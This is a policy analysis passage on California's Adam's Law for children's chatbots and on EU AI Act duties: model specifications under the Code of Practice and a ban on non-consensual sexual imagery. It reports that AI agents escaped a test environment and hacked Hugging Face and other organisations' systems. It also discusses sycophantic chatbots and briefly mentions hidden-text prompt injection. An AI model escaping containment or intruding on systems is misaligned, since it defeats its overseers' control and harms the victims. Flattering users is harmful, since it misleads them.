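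| Discouraging the child from taking concerns to a professional or suitable adult | Yes | Encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources (December 2025) | Close |
| Discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns | Yes | Break reminders, but no described rule on what the model says | Partial |
| Claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human | Yes, without "capable of emotion" | No claims to be human or sentient (August 2026) | Close |
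| Soliciting gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship | Yes | None | None |
| Facilitating advertising that breaks the law's advertising rules | Yes, in broader form | None | None |
| Expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child | No | Extra care with romantic role-play (December 2025); no romantic engagement (August 2026) | Close |
| Claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship | No | No encouraging of emotional dependence (August 2026) | Partial |
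| Encouraging reliance on it for emotional support | No | No encouraging of emotional dependence (August 2026) | Close |
| Using excessive praise or flattery for the context | Yes, as "excessively sycophantic" responses | None | None |
| Encouraging the child to evade parental controls or hide their use | No | Extra care with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret (December 2025) | Partial |

Six of the fourteen are close matches, four are partial and four have no counterpart. Most of the close matches concern subjects that OpenAI and the legislature had heard the same complaints about. On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about parents' reports of chatbots that pursued romances with children and told them to hide it, encouraged eating disorders and drug use, or claimed to be real people who felt abandoned. OpenAI published its principles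 nine days later. The following summer, the committee quoted the letter at length and highlighted the recommendations that the bill would carry out.

OpenAI probably could not have written such principles from scratch in nine days, and it had already shown a draft to the American Psychological Association. The letter therefore explains the law better than it explains OpenAI's rules. But it shows how both could have covered the same subjects without either copying the other.

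OpenAI may even have adopted its rules on sentience and emotional dependence after they were proposed in California. Its December announcement did not mention them. In August, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* attributed them to an "updated" under-18 Model Spec. By then the January ballot measure had proposed to prevent emotional dependence, and the June bill had barred chatbots from claiming to be sentient. However, the announcement only summarised the December principles, which could have contained both rules.

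### The ban on simulated romance

The romance clause is the best test of whether California copied OpenAI, because it closely matches OpenAI's rule and was not in every version of the bill.

The committee's examples of the conduct that AB 1064 targeted were encouragement of self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, and sexually explicit interactions. It did not list romance without explicit content. Padilla's office nevertheless described the later law's whole list of harmful outputs, including "romantic roleplaying", as building on AB 1064. The vetoed bill is therefore a plausible source for the list, but this evidence doesn't show that it contained a romance clause.

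OpenAI's December 2025 principles required its models to avoid immersive romantic role-play and first-person intimacy with teenagers, even when the content wasn't graphic, CDO Magazine reported. OpenAI published this product choice before any version of SB 1119 is known to have contained such a clause.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a proposed ballot measure that merged two competing initiatives. One provision would have prevented AI systems from "simulating romantic relationships" with children. Common Sense Media (2026) stated that it had written the measure and that OpenAI supported it. Common Sense Media had also sponsored the vetoed bill, AB 1064, so it connects that bill to the ballot measure at least as clearly as OpenAI does.

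According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), OpenAI also released safety policies in March that competitors and other developers could choose to use as prompts. One of them covers romantic or violent role-play.

That month, a coalition of child-safety, civil-society and technology-policy groups opposed the ballot measure in an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold. SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, were intended to build on the measure's framework.

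Yet the committee's summary of the 25 June version does not include simulated romance in the bill's list of forbidden conduct, although OpenAI's rule on it had been public for six months and the ballot measure had offered similar language. The legislature was therefore unlikely to be copying OpenAI's principles, since it left out one of the most prominent.

The pressure to add it came from a teachers' union and two other groups. The union, CFT, asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted the California bill to borrow from a New York bill that built on AB 1064. Committee staff suggested aligning the two bills to meet these requests. By the end of August, the California bill covered "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child", along with claiming a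 special relationship and encouraging emotional reliance.

The final wording is narrower than what CFT wanted, since it does not forbid a chatbot to act like a friend. It also differs from OpenAI's. If a teenager asked ChatGPT to play one of two fictional lovers, OpenAI's rule against romantic role-play would probably prevent it. The law might not cover that scene if the teenager is only its author, because it applies to romantic interest in the child. But it clearly covers a chatbot that tells a child "I think I'm falling for you" during a homework session, even though nobody has started a role-play.

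Advocates and the New York bill therefore explain the clause's late arrival better than OpenAI's example. OpenAI's practice may still have made the clause easier to pass. OpenAI had prohibited chatbot romance with teenagers since December, so it had little reason to fight a ban in August, and legislators could point to it as a large developer that already claimed to comply.

### From sycophancy to flattery

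The history of the flattery clause is clearer from the bill itself. The June version prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses to children. It defined responses as sycophantic if they validated a user's preferences or desires mainly to increase engagement, and as excessively so if they were likely to undermine the user's autonomy or choices. The second condition came from the definition of dark patterns, or manipulative interface designs, in California's consumer privacy law.

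The committee supported its concern with research by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. On average, AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour by users 49% more often than people's answers. Participants who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to resolve a quarrel, but they also trusted the AI more. A company that measures success by repeat use could therefore have a reason to keep its AI sycophantic.

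AB 1064 may already have had such a clause, but this is less certain. Padilla's office included "excessive praise or flattery" in the list that it traced to the vetoed bill, but the committee's summary of AB 1064 does not mention sycophancy. Either way, the new bill's authors had a prominent source for the idea, because the attorneys general had made sycophancy a central complaint in December.

Industry groups objected to the June wording. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called "sycophantic" a pejorative term with a subjective definition and asked for a ban on specific conduct instead. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, thought the rule was too vague to follow and might violate the First Amendment. Committee staff invited the bill's author to clarify the wording, and the enacted clause prohibits "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate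 to the context".

The new wording is more concrete but covers less. A chatbot that calls an ordinary essay a work of genius probably breaches it, but one that agrees with a teenager's mistaken belief that all her friends hate her may not, because it hasn't praised anything. That kind of agreement was closer to what the committee and the attorneys general feared.

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, could test the clause because it lets teenagers choose how friendly, warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. Torney and Radesky, writing for Common Sense Media's research institute, warned that a warm, customised voice could affect a teenager emotionally even if the model never claims to have feelings. Under Adam's Law, a court might have to decide how much praise is proportionate when the child has asked for more enthusiasm.

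### The negotiations

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, gave the company's account of the law's origins in a letter sent to Newsom on 28 August. She wrote that the bill "builds on youth safety measures that OpenAI has long supported and advanced", and named the company's products, its policy principles, its advocacy in California and the ballot measure.

OpenAI claims support, not authorship, and it had reasons to do so. It is associated with Adam Raine's death and benefits if people see the law named after him as an extension of its own work. The claim about the ballot measure is well supported, since the committee independently wrote that the bill built on that framework. The claim about products is harder to confirm, because neither the committee nor the authors' press release attributes any clause to OpenAI's under-18 principles.

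Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that O'Leary also negotiated with all three authors, and that the discussions sometimes became heated. OpenAI described its role as explaining how current models work and how they differ from social media. Its spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, avoided most of the duties. If the spokesperson was right, a change that industry won cannot be credited to OpenAI alone, although OpenAI also had an interest in appearing to be just one of many companies involved.

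The last round of amendments came on Friday 28 August, the date of O'Leary's letter and three days before the bill passed. They narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relayed Politico's reporting that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to reach the governor the previous week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly, and nobody has shown that Altman's attempt caused the amendments.

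The law gives families weaker rights to sue than the June bill did. The bill let them seek punitive damages, which the law does not mention. The law also sets thresholds for financial and emotional harm and prevents families from suing over a violation under California's general unfair-competition statute. But by July the Chamber of Commerce coalition had called the bill's liability rules excessively punitive, so OpenAI was not the only company with an interest in weakening them.

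Other changes went in both directions:

| Subject | Bill of 25 June | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every year, once the Attorney General has adopted rules | Every two years, with the first by 2029 for existing chatbots |
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Alerts to linked parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm | For an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, with a direct crisis-line connection as an alternative |
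| Push notifications | Off during certain hours | Off at all times by default |
| Public access to other people's incident reports | Yes | No provision |
| Forbidden conduct | No clauses on romance, special relationships, emotional reliance or concealment | All four added |

The companies got less frequent paperwork and less exposure to lawsuits, but more rules for how their chatbots behave. This favoured OpenAI if its models already followed most of the added rules. A competitor whose product depended on romantic or emotional attachment would have gained the same legal relief but would have had to change much more.

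### Memory and time limits

The law requires memory to be off by default for children under 16, which OpenAI had argued against. In the letter, O'Leary called memory "integral" to a safe experience because it lets ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently, recognise worrying patterns over time and support learning. OpenAI's 2025 parental controls already let parents turn memory off, but under the law it stays off unless a parent turns it on.

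A chatbot's long memory can help or harm a child. If a teenager mentions skipping meals in March and dizziness in May, a chatbot that remembers both might detect an eating disorder. But it might also keep returning to a dark subject, or use what it knows about the child to make the relationship feel special. The law is meant to allow the protective use, so its definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety, for identifying the user or for applying their preferences.

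A further exception lets an operator leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective controls to keep memory from weakening its safety measures, for example by preventing the chatbot from bringing up earlier conversations about risky topics. These teenagers may also save a conversation and return to it later, as long as the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile. The law does not give younger children the same express permission.

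The June bill was stricter and would have put children in an "ephemeral mode" that deleted conversations from the operator's systems within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory. TechNet opposed this as a universal default, and O'Leary later praised the bill's authors for preserving "responsible uses of memory". The developers' arguments probably made the most difference to the law's exceptions. But there was also a good reason to drop ephemeral mode apart from developers' interests, because rapid deletion could have destroyed the conversations that a family would need after a death. The enacted law instead requires operators to preserve such records.

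The time limits stayed almost the same as in June. OpenAI's letter mentioned break reminders, Quiet Hours and Study Hours for teenagers, but no automatic limit of one hour per session or two hours per day. TechNet objected that limits designed for companionship apps would also apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. According to OpenAI, nearly nine in ten teenage ChatGPT users use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. This supports TechNet's objection, but the figure does not measure how long they spend on each activity or how many also seek companionship.

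Other companies offer closer precedents for the time limits than OpenAI does. The committee noted that Meta's parental controls for its chatbots included daily time limits, and Character.AI had been showing users a notice after an hour since 2024. The legal rule goes further than either feature, because it stops a child's session unless a parent has changed the setting. If California drew on developers' practice, it turned optional or advisory features into defaults that most children will keep.

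### Who followed whom?

OpenAI wanted lawmakers to use its ideas. Axios reported that the company's November 2025 blueprint was partly an attempt to preempt criticism and shape norms for teenagers' use of AI. These aims are compatible because a company will spend less complying with a law based on its existing product than with one written by its critics.

OpenAI's wider strategy changed in the same way. In 2025, as Forlini recounts, the company favoured a national approach, and one of its policy executives, Chris Lehane, wrote sympathetically about a federal moratorium on state AI laws. A year later, the company was helping to negotiate a state AI law. By the time it published its under-18 principles, California's legislature had passed AB 1064 once and the governor had publicly committed to a replacement, so OpenAI could be fairly sure that some rules for teenagers were coming, though not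 which ones.

ChatGPT for Teens fits that explanation better than the December principles do. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presents the product as a continuation of its earlier parental controls, principles and age prediction, and some of the work clearly began long before the launch. But OpenAI launched it only thirteen days before the bill passed, when the main requirements had been public for months. O'Leary then cited the product in her letter as proof that OpenAI had already put the law's commitments into practice.

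The evidence better supports the view that OpenAI anticipated the law, and that OpenAI and legislators responded to the same pressures, than the view that legislators copied OpenAI's rules. OpenAI helped put a broad framework before the legislature through the ballot measure, and developers probably won the exceptions for memory. But the specific conduct rules probably came from AB 1064, the attorneys general's letter, the New York bill and the allegations about Adam Raine. The early date of OpenAI's romance rule is weak evidence against those sources, especially since the bill still had no romance clause in June.

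## The EU code and published model specifications

California's legislature decided what a chatbot should not do with a child, but the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, leaves most such decisions to developers. It does commit the developers of the most advanced models to write down how they intend those models to behave and to give the text to a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing such documents, so the Code is a clearer example than Adam's Law of a developer's practice becoming a duty for others.

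### How a voluntary code gains force

The EU AI Act sets the underlying duties for general-purpose models, the versatile models behind chatbots and many other tools. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their providers must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A model generally belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Between 5 and 15 companies worldwide have such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

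The Code describes measures that would fulfil these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is limited to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* promises signatories increased trust. However, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, acknowledges that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

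In its guidelines, the Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" against the Code. Chan (2026) therefore expects the Code to serve as a benchmark for non-signatories too, in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI. A non-signatory without a model specification would not automatically break the law, but a gap analysis would reveal the omission, and the company would have to explain how a regulator could judge its safeguards without a specification.

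### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. These duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until a year later, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective steps. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

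The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, external testing and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. According to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and mentioned several Chinese firms.

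Both American companies had disclosed serious incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the companies briefed the Commission before telling the public. The AI Office still found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

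In a follow-up request, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to press coverage collected in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* noted that the Commission had so far imposed no penalty. The Act exempts some pre-release research, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing.

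None of the reported questions concerns a model specification, so the AI Office has given little public indication of how strictly it will interpret that part of the Code.

### What Measure 7.1 requires

Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they put the model on the market. Under Measure 7.1, point (4), the report must specify how the company intends the model to operate. The specification has four parts:

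- **Principles:** the rules the model should follow, such as OpenAI's rule against sycophancy.
- **Priorities:** how the model should rank different kinds of principles and instructions. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a web page that contains hidden text telling the model to do something else.
- **Refusal topics:** the subjects on which the model should decline instructions, such as sexual content involving minors.
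- **System prompt:** the wording of the company's standing instructions to the model.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. But a signatory must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive details. The chapter does not require it to publish the specification itself.

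A company that the AI Office believes is acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. The interim report must justify the decision to release the model but need not include the specification. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office learns how its developer wants it to behave.

Signatories must share the model's specification, where appropriate, with the teams that evaluate the model, including independent ones. An evaluator who finds that the model answers questions about explosives can use it to tell whether the developer intended this or the safeguards failed.

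### Did the practice come first?

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023, and OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. Work on the Code began in October 2024 and produced three public drafts before the final version. Both companies' documents therefore predate the Code's clause on specifications, regardless of which draft introduced it.

The wording also suggests that the drafters knew at least one developer had already put such a document online. They describe the required text as "often known as a 'model specification'" and allow companies to supply it through a link. The part on priorities resembles the chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec, which ranks instructions by their source.

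But the whole list does not match any one company's publications. When Chan compared them in March 2026, OpenAI had published a detailed specification but not its system prompts, while xAI, the developer of Grok, had published its prompts but relied on them to set out its rules. The drafters seem to have combined several companies' practices.

The final text does not show who proposed the clause. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND as guidance on protecting models from theft, but it cites no developer's specification as an example to follow. A regulator would have had its own reason to ask for this information, since it is hard to judge a safeguard without knowing what it should prevent. The request may therefore have arisen independently of developers, but the document's name and form probably came from them.

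The Code may in turn have influenced the companies. Chan points out that an earlier version of Claude's Constitution contained no principles on how independently the model should act. Such principles matter for loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess. By March 2026, months after the Code's publication, Anthropic had a much more detailed constitution. Anthropic may have had other reasons to expand it, so the timing alone does not show that the Code caused the change.

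### How much detail is enough

The Code requires companies to specify their principles but doesn't say in how much detail. Chan bases his answer on the specification's purpose. He argues that it helps the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards suit the risks of its model, for two reasons. First, a specification can itself be a safeguard, because some developers train their models on it and it gives them a standard for noticing when a model misbehaves. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding it more sycophantic than intended. Second, the specification is part of the Model Report, which is meant to inform the AI Office about risks and safeguards.

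From this purpose Chan derives a rubric with four criteria:

| Criterion | What the specification should contain | How the AI Office could check |
|---|---|---|
| Significant behaviours | All intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk | Compare it with the company's advertisements, safety framework and evaluations |
| Thorough principles | Every detail that could significantly change the risk | Look for rules that leave dangerous requests undecided |
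| Conflicts | How the model should handle significant clashes between principles and instructions | Try known clashes, such as honesty against withholding dangerous information |
| System prompts | The prompts for all the company's own products that use the model | Compare them with prompts that outsiders have extracted |

For instance, if a company advertises a model that can work unsupervised for hours, it presumably has intentions about the model's autonomy. The AI Office could then ask why the specification omits them. Chan also thinks a company cannot avoid the duty by claiming to have no intentions, because the Code is written on the assumption that they exist. Other parts of the Code require certain items only "if available", but this clause has no such exception.

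The task is manageable because it is limited to significant conflicts. Chan counts more than 30 principles in OpenAI's Model Spec and more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of them. (Thirty principles make only 435 pairs, so a figure above 800 implies either about 41 principles or counting each pair twice.) Few of these conflicts could contribute to a catastrophe, so a company would waste effort by resolving every one in advance.

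Chan's reading is unofficial, and he presents it as his own view. But the Code's recitals, which introduce its commitments, support his method. One calls for interpretation according to purpose, and another ties the level of detail in reports to the size of the risk. Markus Anderljung, whom Chan thanks for comments, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the chapter.

The criterion on system prompts is the most open to dispute. A company could argue that one standard prompt is enough, because the Code refers to "the system prompt", in the singular, and a recital limits the chapter to models rather than the products built on them. Chan replies that different prompts can create different risks, and under the same recital, signatories should also consider the software around a model where they can reasonably foresee it. He does not think developers must collect the prompts their business customers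 write.

Chan's focus on systemic risk would excuse companies from describing much of the behaviour at issue in earlier disputes about chatbots. The Code's risk of "harmful manipulation" involves large populations or important decision-makers, so a chatbot that flirts with one teenager does not obviously qualify. Companies must consider public mental health when they look for further systemic risks, but they may conclude that their model poses no such risk. The clause refers to the model's principles without limiting them to systemic risk, so the AI Office could read it more broadly than Chan does.

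### Why "do not help build chemical weapons" is too vague

Suppose a company submits the rule "do not help build chemical weapons". The model should clearly refuse to give a recipe for nerve gas. But the rule does not settle whether the model may explain to a medical student how nerve agents affect the body, or tell a historian how the 1995 Tokyo subway attackers were caught. So a strict developer and a permissive one could adopt the same rule and train very different models.

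The difference matters to a regulator because basic facts can help an attacker but also educate people and aid defenders, as Chan notes about such weapons in general. The AI Office cannot judge how a company has balanced these effects if the company doesn't disclose which facts its chatbot may provide.

A sufficient entry need not be long. Chan would accept a rule against giving any information related to building such weapons, "even general factual information". That would make the model useless to the medical student, but nobody could misunderstand it. A company that wanted to answer the student would have more to explain, and might write:

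> The model may discuss the history of chemical weapons, the treaties that ban them, their general effects on the body and the treatment of victims. It must refuse to help anyone make, obtain, improve or release these weapons. These limits also apply to fiction, translation and requests spread over several messages, and to users who say they are researchers. Neither a user nor a system prompt can remove them. When the model refuses, it should say so and must not give false information instead.

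The first two sentences define the scope of the principle and the topic of refusal. The others resolve likely conflicts with users' instructions, a business customer's prompt and the principle of honesty. It is still somewhat unclear what counts as a "general" effect, but the company could make this clearer with examples of permitted and forbidden answers.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI compared

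Chan used the three companies' public documents to illustrate different levels of detail, without grading them. Their positions in March 2026 were as follows:

| Company | Principles | System prompts released |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Descriptions, examples and exceptions for every principle, with a chain of command for conflicts | None |
| Anthropic | Broad ethical principles, explained at much greater length than in an earlier version | Web, iPhone and Android apps |
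| xAI | Specific rules in Grok 4's chat prompt, without examples or detailed descriptions | Chat assistant, assistant on X, and the service for software developers |

OpenAI's format comes closest to what the chemical weapons example requires, because its examples and exceptions show where a rule stops applying. Its weakness was that outsiders could read OpenAI's general rules but not the prompts that gave ChatGPT further instructions.

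xAI's rules have the opposite problem. One of them disallows requests from users who intend to engage in "Conducting cyber attacks, including ransomware and DDoS attacks". That identifies the subject, but it doesn't settle whether Grok may explain to a hospital's security staff how a past ransomware attack worked. If xAI submitted only this prompt as its specification, it would probably fall short on Chan's criterion of thorough principles. He also warns that a system prompt is not necessarily a specification.

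It is less clear whether Anthropic's newer constitution meets the Code's requirements. In an earlier version, Anthropic asked Claude to choose the response that most encouraged "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", without further explanation. A regulator would have learned almost nothing from it about how Claude should handle requests about chemical weapons. The newer version explains its principles much more fully, but even a long account of what it means to be ethical can leave it unclear how Claude should respond to a particular request. Anthropic may therefore still need the separate list of refusal topics that the Code requires.

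Published prompts are also useful only while they are current. A company can change a prompt within minutes. Grok's prompts differed between products, and one political instruction appeared only in the chat version. Chan suggests that the AI Office ask for evidence of how companies prevent unauthorised changes.

These comparisons cover only public documents. A company may give the AI Office a fuller specification in confidence, so a vague public document does not prove that the company has broken its commitment.

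### What the duty leaves to developers

Measure 7.1 of the Code requires a signatory to tell the AI Office how it intends its model to behave, but does not require it to adopt another company's rules. One developer could submit a strict rule on chemical weapons and another a more permissive one, and both would meet the requirement. The AI Act prohibits some products outright, such as certain image tools, but this measure requires only disclosure.

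Other parts of the Code do restrict behaviour. Signatories may release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and they must adopt appropriate safeguards. If a company's specification allowed its model to give detailed help with nerve agents, the AI Office could object under those commitments. But it would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate for the risk, not merely that OpenAI's models refuse more.

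The AI Office will also be able to compare the specifications of nearly all the leading developers. If four developers have their chatbots refuse a type of request and a fifth allows it, officials are likely to ask the fifth to justify its choice. That could push companies towards similar rules without any formal requirement, but the public may never learn of it, because the reports are confidential.

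A description's reliability also depends on the company that writes it. In an open letter in November 2026, The Future Society and two other groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify them. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, which might let it check whether a model refuses requests as its specification requires.

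### Whether one company's safeguards become a yardstick

Some provisions of the Code do measure companies against each other. Safety measures must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines partly in terms of "best practice" and "state of the art". Best practice is what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at the time. State of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice. According to one recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced.

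If one developer built a filter that caught far more requests for weapons, and its competitors accepted it as the best available, the AI Office could ask a signatory with an older filter why it had not improved. The signatory would not have to copy the design. Samwald and colleagues allow for alternatives that are at least as safe and more efficient, and suggest that other companies consider adopting them.

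This pressure is greater on testing than on chatbot behaviour. The Code explicitly requires evaluations and risk modelling methods to be "at least state-of-the-art", but requires safety mitigations only to be appropriate. Just one of its eight examples of mitigations includes training a model to refuse requests. A developer's new way of testing for dangerous knowledge is therefore more likely to become a standard for its competitors than its decision about which questions its chatbot should answer.

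In practice, companies will mostly use the provision on "similarly safe or safer" models to compare a new model with their own earlier ones, not with competitors' models. If the new model qualifies, the company is exempt from some duties, including independent external evaluation before release and publication of a summary. To qualify, the model must score no higher than a safe reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from minor differences that add no material risk. It must also have no known differences, for example in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

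The company must know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company knows its own models this well. It assumes the same of a competitor's model only if the company has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces). Anthropic is unlikely to have that information about ChatGPT. A model that anyone can download is a more realistic reference model, although its parameters alone may not be enough.

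Competitors affect each other's duties more directly in two other parts of the Code. If a serious incident involves a similar model from another company, a signatory may have to reassess its own framework or update its Model Report. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a developer of comparable agents might have had to reconsider whether the risks from its own agents were still acceptable. A signatory also need not follow the Code's commitment on protecting a model from theft if a more capable model is already available to download, so one company's decision to release its model's parameters can exempt others.

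### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. A later European Commission list names 21 companies that signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI, plus xAI, which signed one chapter. Most of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk and so do not have to give the AI Office a specification.

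Some companies signed the Code despite objecting to it. In early July 2025, Mistral and the German developer Black Forest Labs joined more than 40 other companies in asking the Commission to postpone the AI Act by two years. Their letter argued that the Code went beyond the law, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had called the Code unworkable. All three are now covered by it, which suggests that they preferred signing to proving compliance on their own.

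xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it "supports AI safety", as The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported, but it did not accept the chapters on transparency and copyright. Because the clause on specifications is in the safety chapter, xAI took on the same duty to describe its models as OpenAI and Anthropic. It must still satisfy the Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means.

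Meta called the Code unworkable and refused to sign any chapter. The major Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026 either, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that refuses to sign does not have to submit a specification in the form the Code prescribes, but the AI Office still supervises it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, inferred from the first requests that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If the AI Office maintains that position, Meta will have to account for its models' intended behaviour in much the same detail as the companies that signed.

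## The EU ban on sexual images made without consent

The EU's Code of Practice mostly leaves developers to decide what their models refuse, but since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies whether or not a company signed the Code. The large developers' policies already ruled out both uses. xAI's did too, but in the winter of 2025 to 2026 its chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real women for almost anyone who asked.

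### What the ban covers

The ban is part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. It adds two points to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices.

Point (ba) bans systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or that show such a person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 directive, except where national law allows the activity, for example when police investigate a crime or testers check whether a model's safeguards work.

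The recitals of the Omnibus narrow point (ba) considerably. It does not apply to cartoons, physically impossible bodies or nudes that don't depict an identifiable person. It also does not apply to partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered, so a fake photograph of a colleague in an ordinary bikini seems to be legal under this provision. Using AI to brighten a leaked nude photograph or change its background is not covered either, because that neither exposes more of the body nor alters a sexual act. A written sexual story about a real person is probably outside the ban too, since text is unlikely to count as "similar material" to a video.

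Both providers and deployers have duties. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce the prohibited material, or if the system foreseeably does so and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to produce that material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly safeguarded image tool to draw shoes does not break the rule, even if the tool accidentally produces an intimate image.

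Private individuals are mostly exempt. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, notes that the Act's duties for deployers do not cover purely personal use. If a pupil uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph, the app's provider may have broken the AI Act, but what happens to the pupil depends on national criminal law.

### What safeguards an image tool needs

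A general image generator can usually draw a naked body, and the Omnibus does not forbid companies to develop that ability. The generator becomes illegal only if it also meets two conditions. The prohibited images must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system must lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent those images and correct observed or reported misuse.

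The recitals list examples of safeguards. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks the tool to remove her clothes. The developer may have excluded explicit pictures from the training data, so that the model draws nudity badly, and trained the model to refuse. One filter can check the instruction before the model acts on it, and another can check the finished image. The developer can also look for accounts that keep rewording the same request, and give the colleague a way to report an image that got through. The Omnibus does not require every safeguard on the list, but William Fry doubts that a provider could rely on its terms of use alone.

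Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The article is stricter and requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. A filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts might satisfy the recitals, but it would let through a thousand images in a million attempts. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before they had final guidance.

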